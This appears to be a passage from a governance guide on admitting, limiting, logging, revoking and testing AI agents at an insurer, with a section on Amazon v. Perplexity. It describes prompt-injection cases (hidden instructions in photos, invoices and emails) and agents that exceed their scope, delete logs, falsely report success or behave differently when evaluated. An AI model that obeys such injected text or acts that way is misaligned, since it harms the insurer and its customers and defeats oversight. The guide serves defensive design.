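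OpenAI lists four questions that a request for access should answer. Existing standards such as OAuth already answer part of each one.

| Question | What a standard token can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what is acting? | Which agent or operator holds the credential | Whether the operator runs it carefully |
| On whose behalf? | The user and the agent, named separately | Whether the user understood what they approved |
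| For what purpose, and within what bounds? | The permitted operations and an expiry time | Whether a permitted operation serves the task |
| How can another system verify and audit this? | A signature that shows who issued the token | Whose log counts in a dispute |

Specialists are still working out how to apply these standards to agents. NIST has an AI Agent Standards Initiative, and its cybersecurity centre was still seeking comments on agent identity in November 2026. At the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, Kasselman and colleagues have submitted a draft on authenticating and authorising AI agents. OpenAI describes it as an individual draft and a work in progress, not an IETF standard. Anyone can submit such a draft, and drafts expire after six months unless renewed.

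A contract that only requires a vendor to "comply with agent identity standards" therefore doesn't commit the vendor to much. A better contract names the mechanism, for example OAuth access tokens that last no more than an hour and identify both the agent and the user. The insurer can check this in an afternoon, and the requirement will still make sense if the draft standards change.

Even a finished standard would not solve prompt injection, because a valid signature on a message doesn't show that its contents are safe to act on. The repair platform can prove that a message came from a particular garage's agent, but the attached photograph may still contain text instructing the insurer's agent to approve the estimate.

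### When the customer sends an agent

Reid and colleagues' warning against assuming that the other party is human applies to every service the insurer built for its customers. When a customer sends an AI personal assistant to use one, the service is dealing with another organisation's agent.

Some of the website's safeguards then stop working. Before a customer lowers their cover, the site shows a list of exclusions and asks them to tick a box. If an assistant ticks it, the insurer has a record of consent, but the customer may never have seen the list. Assistants can also work much faster than people. If 8,000 customers each requested three renewal quotes in a month, the site would receive 24,000 requests. If their assistants each tried 300 combinations of answers to find the cheapest quote, it would receive 2.4 million, some with untrue answers.

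Customer data may also end up with a company the insurer has never dealt with. Some assistants work by sending screenshots to their provider's servers, so a customer's policy details go there too. The customer may have the right to share them this way, but the insurer should know about it when investigating how somebody's details leaked.

The insurer can set limits that work whether or not an assistant declares itself. It can cap the number of quotes per customer and require approval on the customer's phone for any change to cover, with the exclusions shown beside the approval button. Approval should require a fingerprint or PIN, since an assistant that can operate the phone might otherwise approve its own request.

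The insurer can also offer assistants a separate entry point with limited tokens, as in Ping Identity's example, so that customers don't have to share their passwords. Assistants are unlikely to use it if it does less than the ordinary website, so it should at least let them look up a policy and get a quote.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Some companies would rather keep customers' agents out altogether. US courts have been considering whether they may do so since November 2025, when Amazon sued Perplexity, the AI company that makes the Comet web browser. Comet has an optional assistant that can shop for its user. According to the appeals court's opinion, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (Smith, 2026), the browser runs on the user's computer, and the assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for using the site.

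Amazon had told Perplexity before and after Comet's release that Perplexity's agents could not use the store. Browsers normally send websites a short label called a user-agent string. Perplexity chose not to use a string that would have revealed the assistant and let Amazon block it.

Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. It argued that Perplexity was entering Amazon's computers because Perplexity's servers directed the assistant, which, unlike an ordinary browser, acts autonomously. According to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025), Amazon called this trespass with "code rather than a lockpick" and complained that the assistant worsened customers' shopping experience.

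Perplexity replied that its servers never connected to Amazon's. It argued that the customer was doing the shopping and that the assistant was software with no intent of its own, like a browser that fills in an address at checkout. It accused Amazon of bullying a smaller company and threatening users' choice. Both companies had commercial reasons for their positions, and Amazon had launched its own AI agents in 2025.

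In March 2026, a district judge ordered Perplexity to stay out of Amazon's systems while the case continued. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), the judge found that a customer's permission was not enough when Amazon had refused access. The appeals court suspended the order and then cancelled it on 4 August. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that the Ninth Circuit was the first federal appeals court to consider how the hacking law applies to AI agents.

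Judge Milan Smith's reasoning depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. The law applies to people and companies, and the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Smith concluded, on the evidence so far, that the customer gains access with the tool's help, and that Perplexity does not gain access merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions. Smith was also concerned that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary customers criminally liable for helping Perplexity get in. Amazon's evidence of harm was also weak, because only one of the several security risks its expert had pointed to involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon's.

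The ruling is narrow and does not give customers a general right to send agents wherever they can log in. Smith did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, such as for a civil wrong, or whether it might gain access if it controlled the assistant more closely. The result might differ for an assistant that runs entirely on its provider's servers and connects to a website from there, because Smith stressed that Perplexity's servers did not communicate directly with Amazon's. He also noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

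Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On 10 September the court left the August ruling in place, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). If the disputed statement concerns how those servers connect to Amazon, the accusation could undermine the facts on which the August ruling relied.

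The evening before, Amazon had started blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Amazon objected that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had said at launch that Muse can use passwords from secure storage without seeing them. People who sent Muse to Amazon's store saw a message that an unauthorised agent was violating conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Constantin observes that Amazon now relies on contract law in both disputes.

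This ruling is binding only in nine western US states, but it is a useful warning elsewhere that hacking law may not keep out an agent a customer has invited. Terms of use bind the customer more clearly than the agent's maker, and the insurer is unlikely to want to sue its own policyholders. Blocking works only on agents the insurer can recognise, and blocking every agent that declares itself would encourage the others to stay hidden. Most organisations would do better to set limits that apply to everyone and give declared agents a useful way to connect than to ban agents.

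### An admission procedure

An organisation can use the same steps for all three kinds of agent, although the details differ. The periods in the table are starting points and don't come from any standard.

| Step | Vendor's agent | Partner's agent | Customer's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify | A named vendor, an owner at the insurer and a separate account | A credential from the platform's operator | A token that names the customer and the assistant |
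| Limit | Only the records and operations its task needs | One claim, with a limit on the total | The customer's own policy, with approval for each change |
| Set an end date | 90 days, unless the owner renews it | When the repair is finished | 30 days, unless the customer renews it |
| Log | Every request, at the insurer's own system | The same, with a shared reference number | The same, with the assistant recorded separately |
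| Revoke | Cancel the token and tell the vendor to stop work | Refuse requests and ask the operator to suspend it | Cancel the token but leave the customer's login |
| Agree terms | Contract | Platform rules | Terms of use and the approval screen |

The end date has to apply to the whole grant. An access token that expires in an hour gives little protection if the vendor also has a refresh token that works for years, since anyone who steals both can keep getting new access tokens. When the grant ends, the owner should renew it only after checking that people still use the agent and that it still needs the same access.

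The insurer should keep its own log because it may not be able to get the vendor's in time. Its systems can record which agent made each request, whom it acted for, what it received and what it changed. The insurer should also limit access to approved network addresses, since that restriction protected Okta.

OpenAI says that stopping an agent and revoking its access are separate operations. Cancelling a token doesn't stop work already under way at the vendor, and stopping the agent may leave a working token with another service. The insurer should test both in advance, including by cancelling a test token and confirming that the agent's next request fails. Revocation also can't recover data the vendor has already copied, so the contract has to cover that data.

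For a vendor's agent, the contract should require the vendor to:

- report any breach that could involve the insurer's tokens or data within a fixed time, such as 24 hours
- state where it stores tokens, and which other companies and models receive the insurer's data
- give notice before adding an action or changing the model, and leave new actions switched off until the insurer accepts them
- provide its records of the agent's actions on request, and keep them for an agreed period
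- stop the agent when the insurer asks, at any hour
- delete the insurer's data at the end and confirm that it has done so.

OpenAI also suggests asking vendors for their threat models and past security audits when they join. A small customer may not get all of this from a large vendor. If the vendor refuses to give notice of new actions, the insurer can compensate by issuing a narrower token, but it can't change any setting to make up for not being told promptly about a breach.

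The obvious place to start is the broker inbox assistant, which still has no owner and no expiry date on its token. If the employee's mailbox holds 48,000 messages and the shared sales folder holds 9,000 files, the assistant can read all 57,000 items. It can also send email to anyone in the employee's name.

The insurer cancels the token first, then makes the head of broker relations the assistant's owner. Brokers' enquiries go to a new mailbox, which holds about 1,500 messages. The assistant gets a separate account that can open only this mailbox, write drafts in it and check when the employee is free. It can't send anything or open the sales folder, and its access ends after 90 days. A hidden instruction in a stranger's email could still make the assistant write a bad draft, but the employee will see the draft before it goes out. A breach at the vendor would expose less than 3 per cent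 of the items it could have exposed before.

None of this required the vendor's help, but changing the contract requires its agreement. The employee had accepted the vendor's standard terms, which promise no notice of a breach. If the vendor won't agree to better terms, the head of broker relations has to decide whether the time the assistant saves is worth the risk to 1,500 messages from brokers, some of which contain details about the brokers' clients.

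## Assigning oversight, testing limits and reclassifying agents

The head of broker relations can weigh that risk because the broker inbox assistant now has an owner. Every agent needs an owner, along with someone to approve it before it starts work, someone to watch it, and someone who can stop it quickly. For some agents one manager can do all four jobs. For others, the jobs fall to people in different departments or companies. The insurer might fill them like this:

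| Category | Who owns it | Who approves it | Who watches it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Departmental | A manager in the department | The head of department, after a security check | The department's staff | The owner or the security team |
| Inter-departmental | One lead owner, with a system owner in each department | Every department whose systems it uses | The lead owner checks the whole result; system owners watch their own systems | Any of the owners, or the security team |
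| Hybrid | The manager whose work it does | The head of department and the security team | The owner; the security team monitors what comes in and goes out | The owner or the security team |
| External-facing | The head of the service that customers use | The head of service, security and compliance | Customer-service staff, including at night | The duty manager or the security team, at any hour |
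| Outside | The manager who needs the access | Security and purchasing | The owner reviews its use; security watches its requests | The insurer can cut off its access; only the vendor can stop the agent |

A hybrid agent that also crosses departments needs a system owner in each of them.

Ownership is clearest for a departmental agent because one manager controls nearly everything that could go wrong. If the leave assistant gives employees the wrong balances, the head of HR receives the complaints, controls the leave records, and can correct the assistant's instructions or switch it off without needing anyone else's approval.

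### Joint ownership across departments

No single department has full control over the onboarding agent. HR could supply the right start date, IT could create the login that HR requested, and finance could use the code it received, yet the new starter could still end up with the wrong access. Each department could show that its part had worked. Reid and colleagues call the hardest version of this problem diffuse causation, where harm comes from many individually reasonable actions, none of them decisive. Since an investigation may never find one person at fault, they suggest assigning accountability to roles in advance.

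Joint ownership starts with a lead owner who answers for the whole result. For an onboarding agent, this could be the head of HR operations, with a named system owner in IT and another in finance. Each system owner approves the operations that the agent may use in their system and can block it there without asking the others. All three owners should have to agree before it restarts, because the department that stopped it may be the only one that knows what went wrong. They also need to settle who repairs any damage and which executive resolves disagreements. Without these rules, each department may assume that another is monitoring the agent.

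The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's communications and media regulator, IMDA, describes how PwC Singapore divides the work on an agent system that drafts internal reports. A risk team advises on controls, a development team builds the system and manages model changes, and staff check the drafts. But one use-case owner remains accountable for responsible use.

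Many organisations have agents without a defined owner. In Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), only 15 per cent of organisations reported that more than three-quarters of their agents had one. Approval also often bypasses the security team. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) reports a survey by the research firm EMA in which chief information or technology officers approved agent deployments at 54.5 per cent of companies and security chiefs at 15.8 per cent. A technology chief may be under pressure to get agents into use, so the security team should at least be able to refuse a deployment.

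### Which actions need a person's approval

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and its counterparts in four other countries, says that people, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. If the agent decides when to ask, a prompt injection can stop it from asking. The insurer's finance system should therefore hold any payment above the limit until an approval arrives, whatever the agent sends.

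IMDA recommends checkpoints for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, such as an agent opening a database it doesn't normally use. At the insurer, actions that need a checkpoint would include paying a new payee, deleting records, changing permissions and filing with a regulator. Sending free-text messages to outsiders should also need one, since nobody can reliably recall them once sent.

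Dayos, an automation company, scored its own IT tickets by how much harm a mistake could do, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. An agent handles about 60 per cent of tickets, including password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. For another 30 per cent, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent does not work on the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes.

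The method is sound, but access requests may not belong in the automatic group. Dayos puts them there because staff can reverse them, yet withdrawing access to a folder does not undo what someone has already read. The insurer would therefore let an agent grant access automatically only to systems without sensitive data.

Reviewers also need to see what they are approving. A prompt such as "Pay £2,400 to a new account for a garage on claim 4471; the account number came from an email received today" gives them a reason to telephone the garage, whereas "Approve payment request?" does not. If no reviewer is available, IMDA advises denying the action by default.

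### How many approvals people can handle

Suppose the insurer's 40 agents each take 200 actions a day and 2 per cent of those actions go to a person for approval. That makes 160 approvals out of 8,000 actions. At three minutes each, reviewing them would take one employee 8 hours, a full working day without a break. This excludes the roughly 200 conversations a day that customer-service staff already complete for the policy assistant.

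At ten times the volume, the insurer would have 1,600 approvals a day, which would take 80 hours to review and require at least ten full-time reviewers. If it kept only one, that person would have 18 seconds for each request, which is enough time to approve it but not to check an account number.

Hiring more reviewers is one answer, but many of these requests don't need judgement. Fixed rules can handle those that ordinary software can check against a record. An invented breakdown of the 1,600 shows how much this could save:

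| Action | Number a day | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| Payment requests for approved claims and known payees | 560 | The finance system compares the payee and amount with the claim record |
| Standard letters to the address on the policy | 440 | Software fills in a fixed template |
| Invoices marked as matched | 260 | The connector compares the totals |
| Internal bookings and file changes | 140 | The system allows them and keeps the old version for 48 hours |
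| Payments to new payees or above the limit | 90 | A person |
| Free-text messages to outsiders | 80 | A person |
| Deletions, permission changes and regulatory filings | 30 | A person |

The fixed rules handle 1,400 of the requests and leave 200 for human review. If one in twenty of the 1,400 fails its check and also goes to a person, people review 270 requests, which takes 13.5 hours. Two reviewers could manage that, and they would mainly see the requests where a mistake would do the most harm.

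Stability Solutions, another company in IMDA's framework, also reviews what goes into an agent. It runs 26 internal agents, and its employees vet outsiders' messages before they reach its first external-facing agent. This is feasible for an agent built to showcase a product, but checking even one message in each of the policy assistant's 50,000 monthly conversations would take 417 hours a month at 30 seconds a message. Stability also lets its internal agents select which data the external agent receives, so what outsiders could learn depends partly on a model's choices.

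Reviewers can also stop paying attention. IMDA suggests tracking how often they reject or change a request and how quickly they respond, because few rejections and fast responses may mean that they approve everything. But reviewers would also reject few requests from an agent that performs well. The insurer can tell the difference by mixing in a few invented requests that a careful reviewer should reject. If someone approves four out of ten of these, the approval step provides much less protection than it appears to.

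### What the log must connect

When a payment goes wrong, investigators need to get from the money back to the person on whose authority the agent acted. The log therefore has to connect five things. For one action by the claims payment agent, it might contain:

| Link | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The person or system on whose authority the agent acted | The claims handler who approved claim 4471 |
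| Agent | The individual running copy and its version | Claims payment agent, copy 3, version 14 |
| Task | A reference number and the limits of the job | Task 88120: pay claim 4471, up to £480 |
| Action | The tool, the destination and the decision to allow or refuse it | Create a request in the finance system; allowed |
| Effect | What changed | Payment request 90312 created for £480 |

OpenAI also recommends recording the policy that applied and any approvals. Evidence of an action's effect should come from the finance system's records, because an agent can report success when nothing happened. If the agent system and the finance system both store the task number, investigators can compare their records.

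A log may show exactly what an agent did, but it often doesn't identify the principal for whom the agent acted. This can happen with two kinds of agent that Reid and colleagues describe: those that use an account shared by several people, and those that serve many users without recording who requested each task. Just over 46 per cent of the companies in EMA's survey could not easily produce a complete record of one agent's activity over the previous 30 days, according to Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*.

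OpenAI advises logging references and decisions while minimising the content recorded. A log that copied every claimant's letter, for example, would become a second store of medical information.

The agent must not be able to change the log. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an agent installs software updates. Someone also asks it to clean up the firewall logs, and it deletes them because its permissions allow it. The Directorate's guidance recommends denying agents write access to logs and holding any request to delete them until a person has reviewed it. The software around the agent can write the log entries instead.

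### What revocation has to reach

To end both an agent's access and its work, revocation has to reach:

- access tokens, refresh tokens and keys, including any that a vendor stores
- open sessions, and earlier decisions to allow access that a system has saved
- jobs that the agent has queued or scheduled
- agents that it has started or passed work to.

In another of the Australian scenarios, an attacker takes over a scheduling component in a customer-support system. Because the agent keeps relying on permission checks made at start-up, the attacker can use account functions that should have needed a new check each time. Only 34.2 per cent of companies in EMA's survey checked authorisation when an agent tried to act.

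The speed of detection and containment matters as much as reach. Mascellino reports that 32.2 per cent of the companies could detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes, while 54.5 per cent needed hours and manual work. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, 58 per cent of organisations needed five hours or longer for detection and response. In those five hours, an agent that takes 200 actions over an eight-hour day would take another 125, or 1,250 at ten times the volume.

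OpenAI recommends running two drills before giving agents broad autonomy, one for a compromised tool and one for an attempt to send out sensitive data. The incident response plan should also state what has to happen before the agent can resume. Otherwise somebody under pressure may restart it before anyone knows what went wrong.

### One test for each category

OpenAI lists eight classes of attack or failure to test for. Five of them match the boundaries of the five categories well enough to give each category its own first test. The insurer would run these on test accounts with invented records.

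| Category and agent | Failure class | Test | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departmental: leave assistant | Disclosure of sensitive data | An employee asks for a colleague's leave dates, first directly and then through a series of indirect questions | The tool returns only the employee's own record |
| Inter-departmental: onboarding agent | Tool misuse and excessive agency | A tester changes a new starter's job code to one with access to payments | IT's system creates no login until the manager confirms it there |
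| Hybrid: invoice matcher | Prompt injection | An invoice contains a hidden instruction to change the supplier's bank details | The bank details stay the same |
| External-facing: policy assistant | Abuse of identity or delegation | A logged-in customer requests a change to someone else's policy, then reuses an old approval | The policy system refuses both |
| Outside: broker inbox assistant | Supply-chain compromise | A tester acts as an intruder at the vendor and uses the assistant's token to send email and open the sales folder | Both attempts fail, and the token stops working once the insurer cancels it |

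The other three classes apply to every agent. To test for poisoned memory, the insurer can plant a false instruction in one task and check whether it affects the next. For runaway execution, it can give the agent a task that never finishes and see whether a limit stops it. For tampering with controls, it can have the agent try to edit its own log.

IMDA describes a more thorough version of the disclosure test used at City Developments, a Singapore property company. The consultancy Knovel tested 28 combinations of seven user accounts and four areas of company data. Testers logged in with restricted accounts and moved gradually towards data they shouldn't see, for example by asking about a hotel's revenue from an account limited to property. They then compared the answers with those that authorised users received, which can expose a leak even when the agent paraphrases the figures.

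A test passes if a rule outside the agent prevents the forbidden effect and the log shows the attempt. The agent must also still be able to do its job, since a policy assistant that refuses every request would otherwise pass.

Because a rule outside the model must enforce the limit, a refusal from the model isn't enough to pass the test. If the model declines to look up a colleague's leave, the request never reaches the HR system, and the boundary hasn't been tested. The tester should then send the forbidden request directly to the HR system with the assistant's credentials. Testing the system's permission check directly also avoids the risk, which the Australian Signals Directorate warns about, that agents may behave differently when someone is evaluating them.

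Where the result depends on the model, a single attempt is weak evidence. If an agent resists 100 independent attempts, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 1 per cent takes about 300 attempts without a failure, and the result covers only the kinds of attack that the testers tried. A fixed rule needs fewer attempts, but the insurer should test it again after any change to the system that enforces it.

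### How often agents exceed their limits

Security vendors paid for the two most prominent surveys on this question. Zenity paid for the Cloud Security Alliance's survey of 445 professionals and helped write the questionnaire, while the Alliance analysed the answers. The Alliance's press release, *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), reports that 53 per cent of organisations had agents that exceeded their intended permissions, and that 47 per cent of respondents had experienced a security incident involving an agent in the past year.

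The first result is worded more narrowly in the survey's own summary, where 53 per cent reported that agents exceed their permissions "occasionally or sometimes". Only 8 per cent answered "never" and the remaining 39 per cent gave some other answer, so the true share with any violation could be well above 53 per cent. Ben Kliger, Zenity's chief executive, called violations routine for nine in ten organisations, but that appears to count everyone who didn't answer "never", including any who answered "rarely" or didn't know.

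EMA surveyed 202 IT and security leaders for Cequence Security, which sells protection for applications and agents. According to Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research*, their organisations had at least 1,000 employees, were deploying or evaluating agents, and were in North America, Europe, the Middle East and Africa. TechInformed reports that 65 per cent had seen an agent act "outside its intended scope or authorized access". Twenty-nine per cent had seen a measurable impact, and 36 per cent had caught the problem before it had one. SecureWorld presents the 29 per cent as a share of the affected companies, which would be 19 per cent of the whole sample, but the two figures add up to 65 only if both are shares of everyone surveyed.

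The difference between 53 and 65 per cent doesn't show that violations are rising, because EMA surveyed only large organisations, asked a different question and counted near misses. With random samples, chance alone could move the first figure by about 5 points and the second by about 7, but neither survey is described as using a random sample.

Both surveys also count organisations instead of agents or actions, so a company with one violation counts the same as a company with a thousand. If every agent had a 2 per cent chance of exceeding its limits in a year, a company with 6 agents would have an 11 per cent chance of at least one violation, while a company with 40 would have a 55 per cent chance. A high percentage of affected companies could therefore mean that agents are unreliable, or just that companies have a lot of them.

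Respondents to the Cloud Security Alliance survey could report only the violations they had noticed, and they probably missed some, since just 16 per cent were highly confident that they could detect threats specific to agents. They also had to judge for themselves what an agent's "intended" permissions were, which is difficult if nobody wrote them down.

Neither survey's published findings separate departmental agents from inter-departmental, hybrid, external-facing or outside ones, so they don't show whether internal agents deserve looser rules or whether agents that cross departments fail more often. The insurer can start collecting that evidence itself by counting blocked attempts and completed violations per 10,000 actions in each category. At 200 actions a day each, its 12 departmental agents reach 10,000 in less than a week.

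### What two government frameworks ask for

CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced the joint guidance on 1 May 2026 with the Australian Signals Directorate, the US National Security Agency, and the cybersecurity centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. Singapore published version 1.5 of its framework on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. Both documents are advice to organisations and recommend mostly the same controls.

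| Subject | Joint guidance | Singapore's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable tasks | Only low-risk, non-sensitive ones | Those whose remaining risk the organisation can accept |
| Responsibility | Policies that name who owns the risk | Defined duties for leaders, product teams, security teams, users and outside suppliers |
| Identity | A separate cryptographic identity, with no access for agents missing from the registry | A unique identity linked to a person, a department or a supervising agent |
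| Permissions | The minimum for the task, checked at every request | The minimum for the task, and generally no more than the authorising user has |
| Approval | A person approves high-impact actions | A person approves high-stakes or irreversible actions, and the organisation audits the reviewers |
| Rollout | In phases, with more autonomy as evidence accumulates | Gradual, by users, tools and systems |
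| Users | Training in AI | Notice that they are dealing with an agent; training that preserves staff's own skills |

They differ mainly on sensitive work. Applied literally, the joint guidance would rule out the insurer's leave assistant, claims summariser and policy assistant, because all three handle personal data. Singapore's framework, by contrast, includes examples of agents doing sensitive work under tight limits. In one, a payroll agent never sees salaries or bank details, because separate protected hardware does the calculations and gives the agent only reference codes.

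The stricter rule makes sense for the defence and infrastructure operators that the joint guidance is mainly meant for, where a mistake could interrupt an essential service. Singapore's approach is more practical for an insurer, but it depends on organisations judging their own risks accurately, and EMA's results give some reason to doubt that they do. Ninety-four per cent of its respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only about a third gave agents the minimum access for their task. An insurer that takes the more permissive approach should therefore base its decision on test results.

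### Events that force a new classification

An agent's category is correct only for the connections it had when somebody sorted it. Five kinds of event should make the owner go back to the sorting questions:

| Event | Example | Question that needs a new answer | New category |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tool | The onboarding agent can order laptops directly from an outside supplier | Where do its actions land? | Hybrid |
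| New data source | The claims payment agent reads repairers' invoices | Whose content does it take in? | Hybrid |
| New user group | Brokers can message the underwriting assistant | Who can instruct it? | External-facing |
| New connected agent | The policy assistant passes customers' requests to the claims summariser | Who can instruct it? | External-facing |
| Vendor change | The vendor takes control of the invoice matcher's instructions | Who governs it? | Outside |

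Other changes, such as a different model, a longer memory or permission to act without approval, don't alter an agent's category but still call for new tests. IMDA suggests a light review for small changes to an agent's instructions and a full review for a new model or more autonomy. That works if the agent's limits are enforced outside the agent, but if a limit exists only in the instructions, changing one sentence can remove it.

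Owners won't report every change, and some won't know that one has happened. The joint guidance advises periodically comparing the registry with the agents actually running. Software can check each night whether permissions, tools and user groups still match the registry. This check won't detect a change inside a vendor's product, so the owner of an outside agent also has to read the vendor's notices and repeat the tests on a schedule.

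The review has to be quick enough for people to use it. Markovic (2026), in *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance*, reports on interviews AWS conducted with 154 executives at 128 organisations. Some teams stopped asking for approval when a two-week experiment had to wait a month for it. The Brazilian bank Bradesco speeds up the decision with a few fixed questions, including whether a project uses personal data and whether a person must stay involved. Each combination of answers determines a risk level and a set of controls. The report also recommends requiring human approval at first and giving agents more autonomy as they prove reliable, like probation for a new employee.

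### The claims payment agent starts reading invoices

Suppose the claims department wants the claims payment agent to read repairers' invoices as well as claim records, so that the insurer stops paying £480 for repairs that cost £400. The lead owner, who manages claims payments, reports the change before anyone connects the invoices. The change makes the agent hybrid, so the security team takes part in the approval. The agent keeps its system owner in finance.

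The first design fails the review because the agent would take the payment amount from the invoice instead of the claim record. A repairer could then influence the payment directly by billing £4,800 for a £480 job or hiding an instruction in the file. In the second design, a separate model with no access to finance reads the invoice and fills in the repairer's number, the claim number and the total. Ordinary software compares the total with the approved amount. The agent requests payment if they match, and a claims handler decides what to pay if they differ. The finance system rejects anything above the approved amount.

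Testers run 300 invoices with hidden instructions. In nine cases, the model that reads them outputs £480 instead of the £400 shown, so the insurer would overpay by £80. The boundary holds because the insurer made the same overpayment on every such invoice before the change, and no request exceeds the approved amount. The stopping test fails because 14 requests that the agent has already queued remain active in the finance system when the security team suspends the agent. Finance adds a rule that freezes an agent's queued requests along with its account, and the second attempt passes.

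For the first month, a claims handler checks every payment based on an invoice. At 60 invoices a day and three minutes each, this takes three hours a day. After that, the handler checks only the invoices that don't match, plus a weekly sample of those that do, because the testers showed that a false match is possible.

Six months later, the insurer joins the car-repair platform, and garages' agents begin writing many of the invoices. Nobody has changed the claims payment agent, and it is still hybrid, but the lead owner has the testers repeat the invoice test because a garage's agent can try hundreds of versions of an invoice in the time a person takes to write one.
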